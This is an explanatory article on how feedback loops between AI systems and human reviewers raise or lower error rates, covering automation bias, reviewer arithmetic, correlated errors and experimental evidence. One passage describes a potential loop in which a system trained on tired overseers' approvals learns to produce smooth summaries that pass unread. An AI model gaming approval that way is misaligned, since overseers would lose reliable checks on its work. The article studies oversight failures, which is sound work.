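# How feedback loops between AI systems and human decision-makers raise or lower error rates

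## What is a feedback loop between people and an AI system?

A feedback loop between people and an AI system exists when people act on the system's output and their actions change the information that the system or other people use next. For example, software that predicts which patients in an intensive care unit will die might wrongly mark one as terminally ill. The clinicians accept the prediction and move the patient to palliative care, and the patient dies prematurely. The hospital's records now contain a death that matches the prediction. When engineers retrain the software on those records, it becomes more likely to make the same mistake with similar patients.

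Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, use this case to illustrate a process they call error amplification. They tested the process in simulations on past hospital data, mostly under the worst-case assumption that clinicians follow every wrong prediction and every one comes true. As the case shows, such an error is hard to see because the records used to measure the software's performance now include its own mistakes. Its measured performance can hold steady or even improve while its real accuracy falls.

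### The basic terms

The software in the example is a decision support system, which sorts information, ranks options or recommends an action, while a person formally decides. The term "feedback" comes from engineering. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary for a control engineering textbook, defines it as the interaction of two or more systems connected so that each influences the other. Engineers call the loop closed if the connections form a cycle and open if something breaks that cycle. In a house with a thermostat, the heater warms the room and the room's temperature switches the heater off, so the loop keeps the temperature near its target. A badly designed loop can make a system unstable or spread the noise from one poor sensor through everything connected to it.

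Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation, or the absence of one, instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. The EU AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, describes it as the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of a system. A clinician makes a commission error if she stops treatment because the software wrongly advised it, and an omission error if she overlooks a deteriorating patient because the software raised no alarm.

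Bias, as distinct from automation bias, means a consistent lean in one direction, while the error rate is the share of cases that come out wrong. Suppose two programs each misjudge 10 patients in 100, an error rate of 10%. The first calls five healthy patients ill and five ill patients healthy, so its bias is zero. The second calls ten healthy patients ill and makes no mistakes the other way, so it leans towards illness by 10 percentage points. Deman (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, quotes a European Commission definition of algorithmic bias as "systematic and repeatable errors" that create unfair outcomes. In a loop, the systematic part matters whether or not the result is unfair to anyone, because scattered mistakes tend to cancel when engineers or analysts pool many records, and a lean does not. Error rate and bias can also diverge. *Data Feedback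 Loops* (2022) reports that retraining a deployed model can make it more useful and more biased at once.

### Three routes back

An AI system's output can come back as an input through the person who uses it, the data the system learns from, or reports and databases that other people consult.

A feedback loop can run through the person without any change in the software. A clinician who has seen forty sound predictions in a row may check the next one less closely, and if she stops making the judgement unaided, she may get worse at it. A glaring mistake can instead make her more careful. Either way, past outputs affect how she judges later ones. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because long use of automation wears down the vigilance and skill that a good check requires. Their position paper draws on decades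 of research on automation, but AI agents that carry out many steps on their own are newer, and much of its evidence about them is early work and users' own accounts.

The intensive care example follows the data route. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers on automated decisions and identifies five points at which a decision can re-enter the process. It can change who turns up to be judged, what those people are like, what their records show, how their cases turn out, and which cases reach the training data. Lending alone can involve all five. A bank that charges a risky borrower more interest makes default more likely, and a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Retraining alone does not create a loop through the training data. If the same data would have arrived whatever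 anyone decided, the loop is open. For example, a rainfall model can learn from new measurements every day, but people's decisions to carry umbrellas don't affect those measurements.

When people repeat an AI system's output in reports and databases, it can come back looking like new evidence. An analyst copies an AI system's assessment into a report, a colleague enters the report in a database, and a third person finds two sources that agree, although there is still only one piece of evidence. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) simulates this process. Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from and what has been done to it. Each of the simulation's three rounds adds one AI-derived report and one to three repetitions by simulated people, none of which contains new information. The number of repetitions depends on trust, which in each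 round is 60% of its previous value plus 40% of the AI's current confidence. Higher confidence therefore increases trust, which leads to more repetition. The simulation assumes this rule, so its results don't show whether real offices behave this way.

In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) describe a military form of the same problem. If commanders judge an operation's effects through the data systems that informed it, they infer the outcome instead of observing it, as they should, and the system's assumptions appear to have been right. They don't give a worked example. The problem can also arise without AI. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* uses simulated cases to describe how doctors' diagnostic errors can enter the medical evidence and mislead later doctors about what a disease looks like.

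The person route and the data route can also combine. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers may treat users' approvals as a sign of success and train the system on them. A tired overseer who approves whatever reads smoothly would then teach the system to produce smooth summaries, which are easier to approve without reading. They present this as a potential loop.

### "Human in the loop"

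Unlike these routes, a single act of approval does not by itself create a feedback loop. Suppose a clinician approves one recommendation and never learns what happened to the patient, nobody retrains the software on the case, and no one else consults the record. Her review may well have caught an error, but nothing from the case can influence later decisions or the software's later recommendations.

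Her position is nonetheless usually called "human in the loop". *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, describes the safeguard as human review, validation or approval of outputs before anyone acts on them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines three common terms: a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Of the three, only the person over the loop, who is furthest from the individual decisions, has the job of finding out how they turned out, and she finds out late.

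The phrase "human in the loop" is confusing partly because of its history. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to three traditions. In aviation, the human prevents harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, the human gives feedback the system can learn from. Only the machine-learning sense includes feedback to the system by definition.

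Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to describing people as "in the loop" of decision systems. A robot's control loop repeatedly takes in information from sensors and sends instructions back to the machinery. They argue that decision systems have no such return path, because nobody routinely expects the outcome of a decision to flow back to the sources that informed it. The phrase also sounds reassuring because keeping a friend "in the loop" ordinarily means keeping her informed. On their account, it suggests a cycle of correction where none exists. They also see a legal temptation to add a nominal reviewer, because some rights under EU data-protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, and such a reviewer can exempt a system from them. They accept the metaphor only for interactive machine learning, in which people's feedback improves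 the model, but add that nobody designs those learning loops to provide oversight.

I think most of this criticism succeeds, with one amendment. -

Many deployed systems have return paths, as the intensive care case illustrates, but these were never built to report mistakes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) says a working control loop needs sensing, decision-making and intervention, repeated until the system reaches its goal. An approver decides and can intervene by refusing, but she usually cannot see what happened afterwards. Without that information, she cannot tell a good approval from a bad one.

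### The arithmetic of a loop

Whether a loop shrinks or enlarges a bias depends on how much of the bias comes back. The simplest model is one line:

next bias = a + g × present bias

Here a is the new bias added in each round, and g is the loop gain, the share of one round's bias that returns in the next. A negative g means the loop counteracts the bias. Suppose the bias starts at zero and a is 2 percentage points, perhaps because a scanner always reads slightly high.

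| Loop gain g | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 13.0 | 20 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 20 | never |
| 1.1 | 2 | 4.2 | 6.6 | 31.9 | never |

At the settling point, the present and next bias are both b, so b = a + gb, which gives b = a/(1 − g). The distance from that point is multiplied by g each round, so the bias settles there only when g lies between −1 and 1. Even the correcting loop in the top row leaves a bias of 1.3 points, because the scanner adds its 2 points every round.

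When the gain g is between 0 and 1, a single error fades if nothing new is added. At a gain of 0.5, a 10-point error falls to 5 points after one round and 2.5 after two. At 0.9, it takes about seven rounds to halve. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender system that initially underestimated one group's interest in an item by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and new clicks gradually removed the underestimate. An error that is repeated every round instead builds up, to twice its original size at a gain of 0.5 and ten times at 0.9. At a gain of 1 or more, it keeps growing until something outside the model stops it, such as an audit or a decision to switch the system off.

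In practice, g is the product of several steps. If clinicians pass on 80% of the software's lean, 75% of that reaches the training records, and the software learns those records faithfully, then g is 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6. Gains from separate routes add up if they act over the same round. If a is still 2 points, a data route with a gain of 0.6 would settle at 5 points by itself, and a reports route with a gain of 0.3 would settle at about 2.9. Together they have a gain of 0.9 and settle at 20 points. An organisation that examined each route separately could find both tolerable and miss their combined effect.

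Researchers have built fuller versions of this model. In *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, Bos and Bosi (2026) track the distortion in what people believe and the distortion in what an AI system produces, each of which feeds the other. They find that the distortions settle only if a single amplification factor is below one. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) finds a similar threshold for one AI system exchanging beliefs with many people. In a group of 101, the loop amplifies itself even if the people and the AI discount each other's reports almost tenfold, because so many weak links connect to the same system. The paper leaves open how far fact-checking, or knowledge the AI gains independently of people, would counteract this amplification.

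All of these models are linear, so doubling the bias doubles the amount that returns. Bos and Bosi treat theirs as an approximation that holds near the truth. Real loops are not linear, because a bias cannot exceed 100 percentage points and people may notice a large bias after missing a small one, so the gain g can fall as the bias grows. The gain can also rise over time if growing trust leads people to check less. A correction that arrives several rounds late may push against a bias that has already gone. Even in the linear model, a gain below −1 makes the bias swing back and forth by more each round, as when people overreact to every mistake.

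A single number for bias also doesn't show whom the bias affects. In another of Pagan and colleagues' simulations, users who received no recommendation left the platform, and newcomers tended to resemble those who remained. The two groups of users began at roughly equal size, but one was less interested in the item on offer. After 10,000 steps, that group had shrunk from 504 of 1,000 users to 89. The way people left and joined created this under-representation rather than amplifying an existing one.

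## When does a person checking a machine lower the error rate?

The errors that enter a feedback loop are those that remain after a person checks the machine's output, including any the checker added. The EU's data-protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines effective human oversight as involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". A reviewer lowers the error rate only if she removes more errors than she adds.

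### One pass through the check

Take yes-or-no calls, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. Overturning a wrong call always makes it right, and overturning a right call always makes it wrong. Let the machine err on a share p of cases, and let the reviewer overturn a share c of its wrong calls and a share f of its right ones. The final errors are the ones she missed plus the ones she introduced:

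final error = p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f

Without her, the error rate would be p. Her review therefore helps only if cp is greater than f(1 − p).

| Machine's error rate (p) | Wrong calls overturned (c) | Right calls overturned (f) | Errors removed per 1,000 cases | Errors added per 1,000 cases | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 2% | 60 | 18 | 5.8% |
| 10% | 15% | 2% | 15 | 18 | 10.3% |
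| 1% | 60% | 2% | 6 | 20 | 2.4% |

In the middle row, the reviewer catches so few errors that the machine would do better alone. In the bottom row, she is as good as in the top row, but the machine has improved. In 1,000 cases, she now has only 10 errors to find and 990 correct decisions she could wrongly overturn.

A more accurate machine therefore needs a reviewer who is better at telling its errors from its correct decisions. If the machine errs on one case in ten and she catches 60% of its errors, she lowers the overall error rate only if she overturns less than about 6.7% of its correct decisions. That limit falls to 0.6% when the machine errs on one case in a hundred, and to 0.06% when it errs on one in a thousand.

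The formula counts all errors equally, but some errors are often more serious than others. In the bottom row, the reviewer adds about 3.3 errors for each one she removes. Her review could still be worthwhile if the errors she removes are missed tumours and those she adds are unnecessary second scans.

The catch rate c is also hard to keep high. Mitchell and colleagues argue that it falls with long use of automation. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people supervising a programming agent, participants were often highly confident even when they missed defects that caused no visible failure.

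### When both judges make the same mistakes

A reviewer's accuracy when she works alone can overstate c if she and the machine tend to fail on the same cases. This may happen because they read the same blurred scan or learned from the same unrepresentative cases. Suppose the machine errs on 10% of cases and a doctor working alone errs on 20%. If their mistakes were unrelated, she would be right on 80% of the cases the machine gets wrong. If both are wrong on 7% of all cases, she is right on only 30% of the machine's errors, even though her overall accuracy is still 80%.

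These errors are correlated, meaning that two judges tend to make them on the same cases, so one seldom catches the other's. The overlap can be measured with a coefficient that is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when the judges always err together. In the example it is 0.42.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people and AI models on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The human judgement was the most common answer among three people. The overlap between people and AI models was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two models, Sonnet and Gemini. On these tasks, then, a person would be a more independent check on a model than another model would.

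Working without AI help, these committees were right on 62.5% of questions and Sonnet on 65.3%. The committees were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of questions, and the reverse happened on 15.5%. Replacing Sonnet's answers with theirs would therefore have raised the error rate from 34.7% to 37.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have cut it to 22%. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that are hard for AI models, so people had more to correct than they would with a machine that rarely errs.

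Overlap can also lead a person to count the same evidence twice when she combines the machine's advice with her own view. Suppose a blood test puts the odds of a disease at 4 to 1 in favor, a probability of 80%. The doctor has seen the result, and the software has based its recommendation on the same result. If she treats the recommendation as new evidence, she multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, and becomes 94% sure.

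*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls this mistake correlation neglect and models its effects mathematically. A person who makes it still gains from the machine's advice if the two know mostly different things. If their knowledge overlaps moderately, the advice makes her decisions worse unless the machine is good enough to make up for the double counting. If the overlap is high, it is always best for either the person or the machine to decide alone. In the model, a machine that keeps improving eventually does better without her, unless she also learns to use it better.

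There is some evidence that people behave this way. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions failed to improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists treated the AI's signal as independent of their own, but they also gave it too little weight, so double counting does not always show up as excessive trust.

It is also hard to make a machine's errors differ from a person's on purpose. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives the error correlations a human-AI pair would need to outperform both of its members, and finds that current models do not naturally meet those conditions on a range of forecasting tasks. Prompts designed to make the models err in the opposite direction from people had limited effect.

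### Telling cases apart and being ready to object

Two reviewers can catch the same share of a machine's errors, one because she recognises wrong calls and the other because she objects to almost everything. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity from criterion, to the supervision of AI. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer can tell a wrong call from a right one, and the criterion is how much evidence of a problem she needs before she objects.

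In the standard version of signal detection theory, the reviewer feels some degree of suspicion about each of the machine's calls. Her suspicion of right calls follows a bell curve, and her suspicion of wrong calls follows another of the same width, centered at a higher level. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. She overturns every call whose suspicion level is above a threshold, called her criterion. Lowering the criterion therefore raises both c, the share of wrong calls she overturns, and f, the share of right calls she overturns.

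In this model, the reviewer who overturns 60% of wrong calls and 2% of right ones has a sensitivity of about 2.3. Her criterion is very close to the best one for a machine that errs on 10% of cases, but much too low for one that errs on 1%. With the second machine, she would do best to object only when she is far surer. She would then catch about 20% of the errors and overturn fewer than one right call in 1,000, and the error rate would fall from 1% to 0.88% instead of rising to 2.4%.

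That is a small gain for the work of reviewing every case. To cut the error by the same proportion as she did for the weaker machine, to about 0.58%, she would need a sensitivity of about 3.1. Telling her to be more careful would not be enough unless it helped her see differences she had been missing. Telling her to be more sceptical could raise the error rate. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) studied language models as overseers. More detail about how a recommendation was made shifted their criterion towards rejection, so they rejected more correct work. People may react differently.

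The machine also has a criterion. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) analyses a person working behind an automated alarm, as on a flight deck or in a power-plant control room. When the alarm sounds, the person examines the data and decides whether to act. Sorkin and Woods modelled the alarm and the person as noisy channels with partly correlated information. They showed that the setting that gives the best detection and false-alarm rates for the alarm alone, which designers usually choose, is not the best setting for the alarm and the person together.

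An invented example shows why. Suppose 100 of 10,000 readings come from real faults. A strict alarm catches 70 of them and raises 50 false alarms, which makes 80 errors. A looser alarm catches 90 but raises 300 false alarms, or 310 errors. Now add an operator who confirms 90% of the real faults that the alarm reports and wrongly acts on 4% of the false alarms:

| Alarm setting | Times it sounds | Errors by the alarm alone | Errors with the operator |
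|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 120 | 80 | 39 |
| Loose | 390 | 310 | 31 |
| Loose, with an overloaded operator | 390 | 310 | 58 |

The loose setting is much worse when the alarm works alone but better when an operator checks it, because she can dismiss a false alarm but never looks at a fault the alarm missed. If 390 alarms tire her until she confirms only 60% of the real faults, as in the bottom row, the advantage disappears. This is why Sorkin and Woods recommended adjusting the alarm to the operator's workload. A test of the software alone therefore cannot show which setting an organisation should use.

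### What the experiments found

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations scored 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

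The relevant comparison depends on what would happen if the person and the software did not work together. If the law requires a person to decide, the comparison is between a person with the software and a person without it, so the gain of 0.64 applies. If an organisation would otherwise let the software act alone, a reviewer has to improve on the software's results.

A person checking an AI usually did not lower the error rate when the AI was the better judge. In experiments where the AI alone outperformed people alone, the combination did worse than the AI, with an effect size of 0.54. Where people alone did better, the combination outperformed both, with an effect size of 0.46. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

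In one experiment, human involvement raised the AI's error rate on one task and lowered it on another. The participants came from the same pool and used the same interface, and the AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so their involvement raised the error rate from the AI's 27% to 31%. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. The error rate fell from 27% to 10%, so people corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors the AI would have made. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. The pooled data fit this hypothesis but do not test it.

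Results also differed by type of task, and the difference was statistically significant. When people chose among a fixed set of options, as they do when checking a machine's yes-or-no calls, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better by 0.19, but with only 34 results, that gain could be chance. Adding explanations or confidence levels to the AI's output made no significant difference on average.

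These averages may not reflect the value of human review in general. Results varied enormously between experiments, which covered only the tasks researchers chose to study, often with online workers or students. Most experiments also measured overall accuracy, which would miss the benefit of a reviewer who prevents a few very serious errors.

Most of the systems in that analysis predate generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative systems, with an almost entirely different set of experiments, and found the same pattern. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people working with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that allowed a comparison with the AI alone, the combinations fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. Removing outlying experiments reduced that shortfall to 0.20.

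The newer analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The person then does the parts she is better at instead of checking a finished answer. But the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory. AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers. The researchers did the human checks themselves and covered only 30 papers at each stage, so the results deserve less confidence than so many figures would normally justify.

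In a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so many of its better answers evidently did not reach the final diagnosis. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) examines seven clinical cases and describes a "dominance trap", in which people make less effort to correct a machine that performs much better than they do. By its analysis, a person and a machine together can still outperform either one alone when the person shows automation bias, provided the person's errors differ enough from the machine's.

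AI help can improve a reviewer's agreement with right answers while damaging her ability to catch wrong ones. Shi and colleagues gave some participants three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and with a short rationale for each. Measured against Sonnet's own answers, the committees' results can be set out in the terms of the formula:

| | Sonnet's errors put right (c) | Sonnet's right answers lost (f) | Final error |
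|---|---|---|---|
| People without help | 36.7% | 23.7% | 37.5% |
| People with Sonnet's candidates | 20.6% | 16.4% | 38.3% |

Total error barely changed, but people now corrected far fewer of Sonnet's mistakes. In a second form of help, Gemini split the question into parts and filled in most of them. This raised overall accuracy by two points, but the share of Gemini's errors that people corrected fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. With either kind of help, people were also less likely to recognise an unsafe plan as unsafe. Shi and colleagues compared conditions but did not establish cause, so the help may not account for all of the change.

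They also tried leaving people's answers unchanged and using software to choose between the person's answer and the model's on each question. Across 260 configurations, even the best rule for each scored an average of 0.3 percentage points below the person or the model alone, whichever was better. People and models made different mistakes, but the software could seldom identify which of them was wrong.

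### Overrides outside the laboratory

A child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides the best evidence that people can catch a machine's mistakes in real work. Its staff decide whether a call about possible abuse or neglect warrants an investigation. In August 2016, the county gave them software that calculates a risk score from 1 to 20 using hundreds of items from public records. The software marked an investigation as mandatory for the highest predicted risks, but staff could decline one with a supervisor's approval.

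The county later discovered that a fault had fed the software wrong values, including zeros that didn't match the records. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made. Most of the displayed scores were correct or close, but some were far off.

Staff were plainly using the software. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the cases whose recalculated score called for a mandatory investigation, and afterwards they investigated 71%. But they did not rely on it alone. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases in which it was too low and about 30% of the others. The social workers who then visited the families offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases, compared with 15% of the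 rest. Staff had evidently identified families who needed help, and so avoided many errors of omission.

Staff were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They declined to investigate 43% of the cases that the software had wrongly marked as mandatory, compared with 34% of all the cases it had marked. The score measures only one of the things staff had to consider, so declining a correctly scored case need not be a mistake. Treating the two figures as c and f would therefore judge staff too harshly, as poor reviewers who would reduce errors only if around two in five of the marks were wrong.

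De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still hear the call and open the original records. The fault had corrupted the numbers used to calculate the score but not the call or the records, so staff had little reason to make the same errors as the software. If the records had been wrong, both could have made the same errors. Staff had also learned to make these decisions before the software arrived, and newcomers might not do as well. The study could not test either explanation because it examined past decisions.

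The evidence on bail judges is much less favourable. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendations, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. In the working-paper version, the other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. If a court could identify those judges in advance, it would get the most accurate decisions by letting only them override the algorithm.

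## How often do people follow a machine's mistakes?

In experiments, people have followed anywhere from about a quarter to four-fifths of a machine's wrong recommendations. The rate depends on the task, what else people have to do at the time, and how easily they can check the answer. Some people would have made the same mistake alone, so a high rate does not by itself show that the machine did harm. Measuring the harm requires a comparison group that works without the machine, which some well-known experiments lacked.

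### The cockpit experiments

Research on automation bias began in aviation, where computers took over much of the monitoring that pilots used to do. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students who used a simplified flight simulator. They steered with a joystick to stay on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. Of 100 events, it handled 88 correctly, missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters told the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

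Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. The aid therefore caused most of the omission errors among students who had it. These students also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, a commission error rate of 65%, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Even so, the aid helped overall. The table gives the average number of events each group handled correctly. For events the aid missed, any response counted as correct.

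| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that it missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which it gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Skitka does not report the 6.0 directly, presumably because students without the aid had no wrong instruction to obey. It is the total minus the other rows. The aid increased correct responses by about 11 on the events it got right and reduced them by about six on the others. At those rates, it would have stopped helping once it failed on roughly one event in five, assuming people relied on it just as much.

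Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) report in *Does automation bias decision-making?* that people without an aid outperformed those with one on the same kind of simulated flight task. This result agrees with the two middle rows of the table but not with the bottom one. Whether an imperfect aid looks harmful depends on whether the score covers only the aid's failures or everything it did.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits also made both kinds of error. Making some pilots formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this link only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable. When explaining their decisions, pilots tended to remember seeing cues they would have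 expected but that had not been there. An investigator relying on such an account could conclude that the instruments had confirmed the machine's mistake.

### Radiologists and other clinicians

In medicine, estimates of the harm vary widely depending on what is compared. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed 74 studies from healthcare and other fields in *Automation Bias* (2012). They pooled the few that allowed it and estimated that wrong advice from clinical decision support raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no support. If clinicians working alone would misjudge 20 cases in 100, wrong advice on all 100 would raise that to about 25.

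In the best-known recent experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

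| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Error rate with 12 wrong suggestions in 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

The last column applies the formula for a reviewer's final error rate. The suggestions alone would have been wrong 30% of the time. The most experienced radiologists barely improved on that rate, and the others did worse. Those less experienced radiologists changed about a fifth of the right suggestions and corrected no more than a quarter of the wrong ones.

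The experiment shows that experience protects people to some extent, but not how much damage the wrong suggestions did, because Dratsch and colleagues did not compare these results with those of radiologists reading without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging reports. If the inexperienced group would have rated only 60% of the scans correctly alone, for example, the 60-point drop in the table would combine a 20-point gain from right suggestions with a 40-point loss from wrong ones. A system that is wrong on 30% of scans is also a poor one, and radiologists might learn to distrust it after working with it for a month.

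*Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a much lower figure from another specialty. When software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from an electrocardiogram, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, the patient received unnecessary drugs.

### Why people miss what is in front of them

Early researchers explained automation bias largely as a way of saving effort. In a definition quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring, Mosier describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, instead explain the bias mainly in terms of attention.

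One account starts with a person who has several tasks and cannot watch everything at once. When a usually reliable aid seems to cover one task, she checks the raw evidence for it less often and attends to the others. The more the other tasks demand, the less attention she gives to this one. If the aid then misses a problem, nothing prompts her to look, and she makes an omission error. If it gives wrong advice, she may make a commission error because she acts before consulting the contrary evidence, looks at it without taking it in, or takes it in and discounts it. While the aid is right, skipping the check does no visible harm, so the habit can grow.

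Skitka tested part of this explanation with a written scenario. Seventy students imagined flying a two-engined aircraft whose computer indicated a fire in engine 1 while its gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which gave the reliability of the computer and the gauges. On a scale from −1 for always following the gauges to +1 for always following the computer, the average was 0.01. Students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable and had no significant preference when the two were equally reliable.

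The bias disappeared when students saw both readings on paper, which suggests that the students in the simulator had mostly failed to check the gauges, rather than checked them and believed the computer instead. But a paper scenario with no joystick and no time limit is an easy test. The bias also disappeared only on average, since some students consistently leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges.

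Laziness could explain many of these errors, since a lazy person also checks less, but it probably doesn't explain all of them. If it did, people who tried hard or looked at the evidence should have avoided them. In the simulator, students with the aid reported as much effort as those without it. They paid less attention to the gauges but did not steer measurably better. In other experiments, some people called up the reading that contradicted the machine and still followed the machine, as if they hadn't taken the reading in. The pilots also remembered cues that never appeared, which is hard to explain as a decision to save effort.

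AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the share of cancers the median reader found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that nothing was there. Eye-tracking gave direct evidence that attention shifted, since readers looked at those cases less often and for less time. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account, but laziness would also make readers look less, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

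The explanations also imply different things about prevention. Urging people to try harder should work if they are lazy, but should do little if their attention is already committed elsewhere. Skitka ran a second simulator experiment with 144 students, split into equal numbers of one-person and two-person crews. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions did not significantly reduce their errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction or having a second crew member.

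One measure that did help was teaching students about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. These students followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. They still overlooked as many unannounced events as everyone else, perhaps because a trained person can check an instruction when it appears but has no prompt to check when there is no instruction.

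Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. The simulator results support a slightly weaker conclusion, that training prevents some commission errors. The evidence that a second crew member doesn't help is even weaker, because the co-pilots in Skitka's experiment had 75 multiplication problems to work on. The experiment mostly showed that adding a busy person does not help.

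### Wrong answers from a language model

Unlike the cockpit aids, which issued short instructions, a chatbot can explain a wrong answer fluently, and people can decide whether to ask it. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments at the Wharton School in which 1,372 people received puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

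Most participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and argue confidently for a tempting wrong answer to others, in random order. In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, participants with access to the chatbot opened it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

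People followed the chatbot on about 42% of the puzzles where it was set to be wrong, counting the puzzles where they didn't open it. Many would have given the same answer anyway, since people without the chatbot got only 45.8% of the puzzles right. Accuracy fell by about 14 percentage points, to 31.5%, with a chatbot set to be wrong, and rose by 25 points, to 71.0%, with one set to be right.

Those figures suggest that the participants were reasonable to use the chatbot, even though it was wrong about half the time. People with access to it got around 51% right on average, five points more than people without it. They would have done better still by rejecting its wrong answers, but worse by ignoring it altogether.

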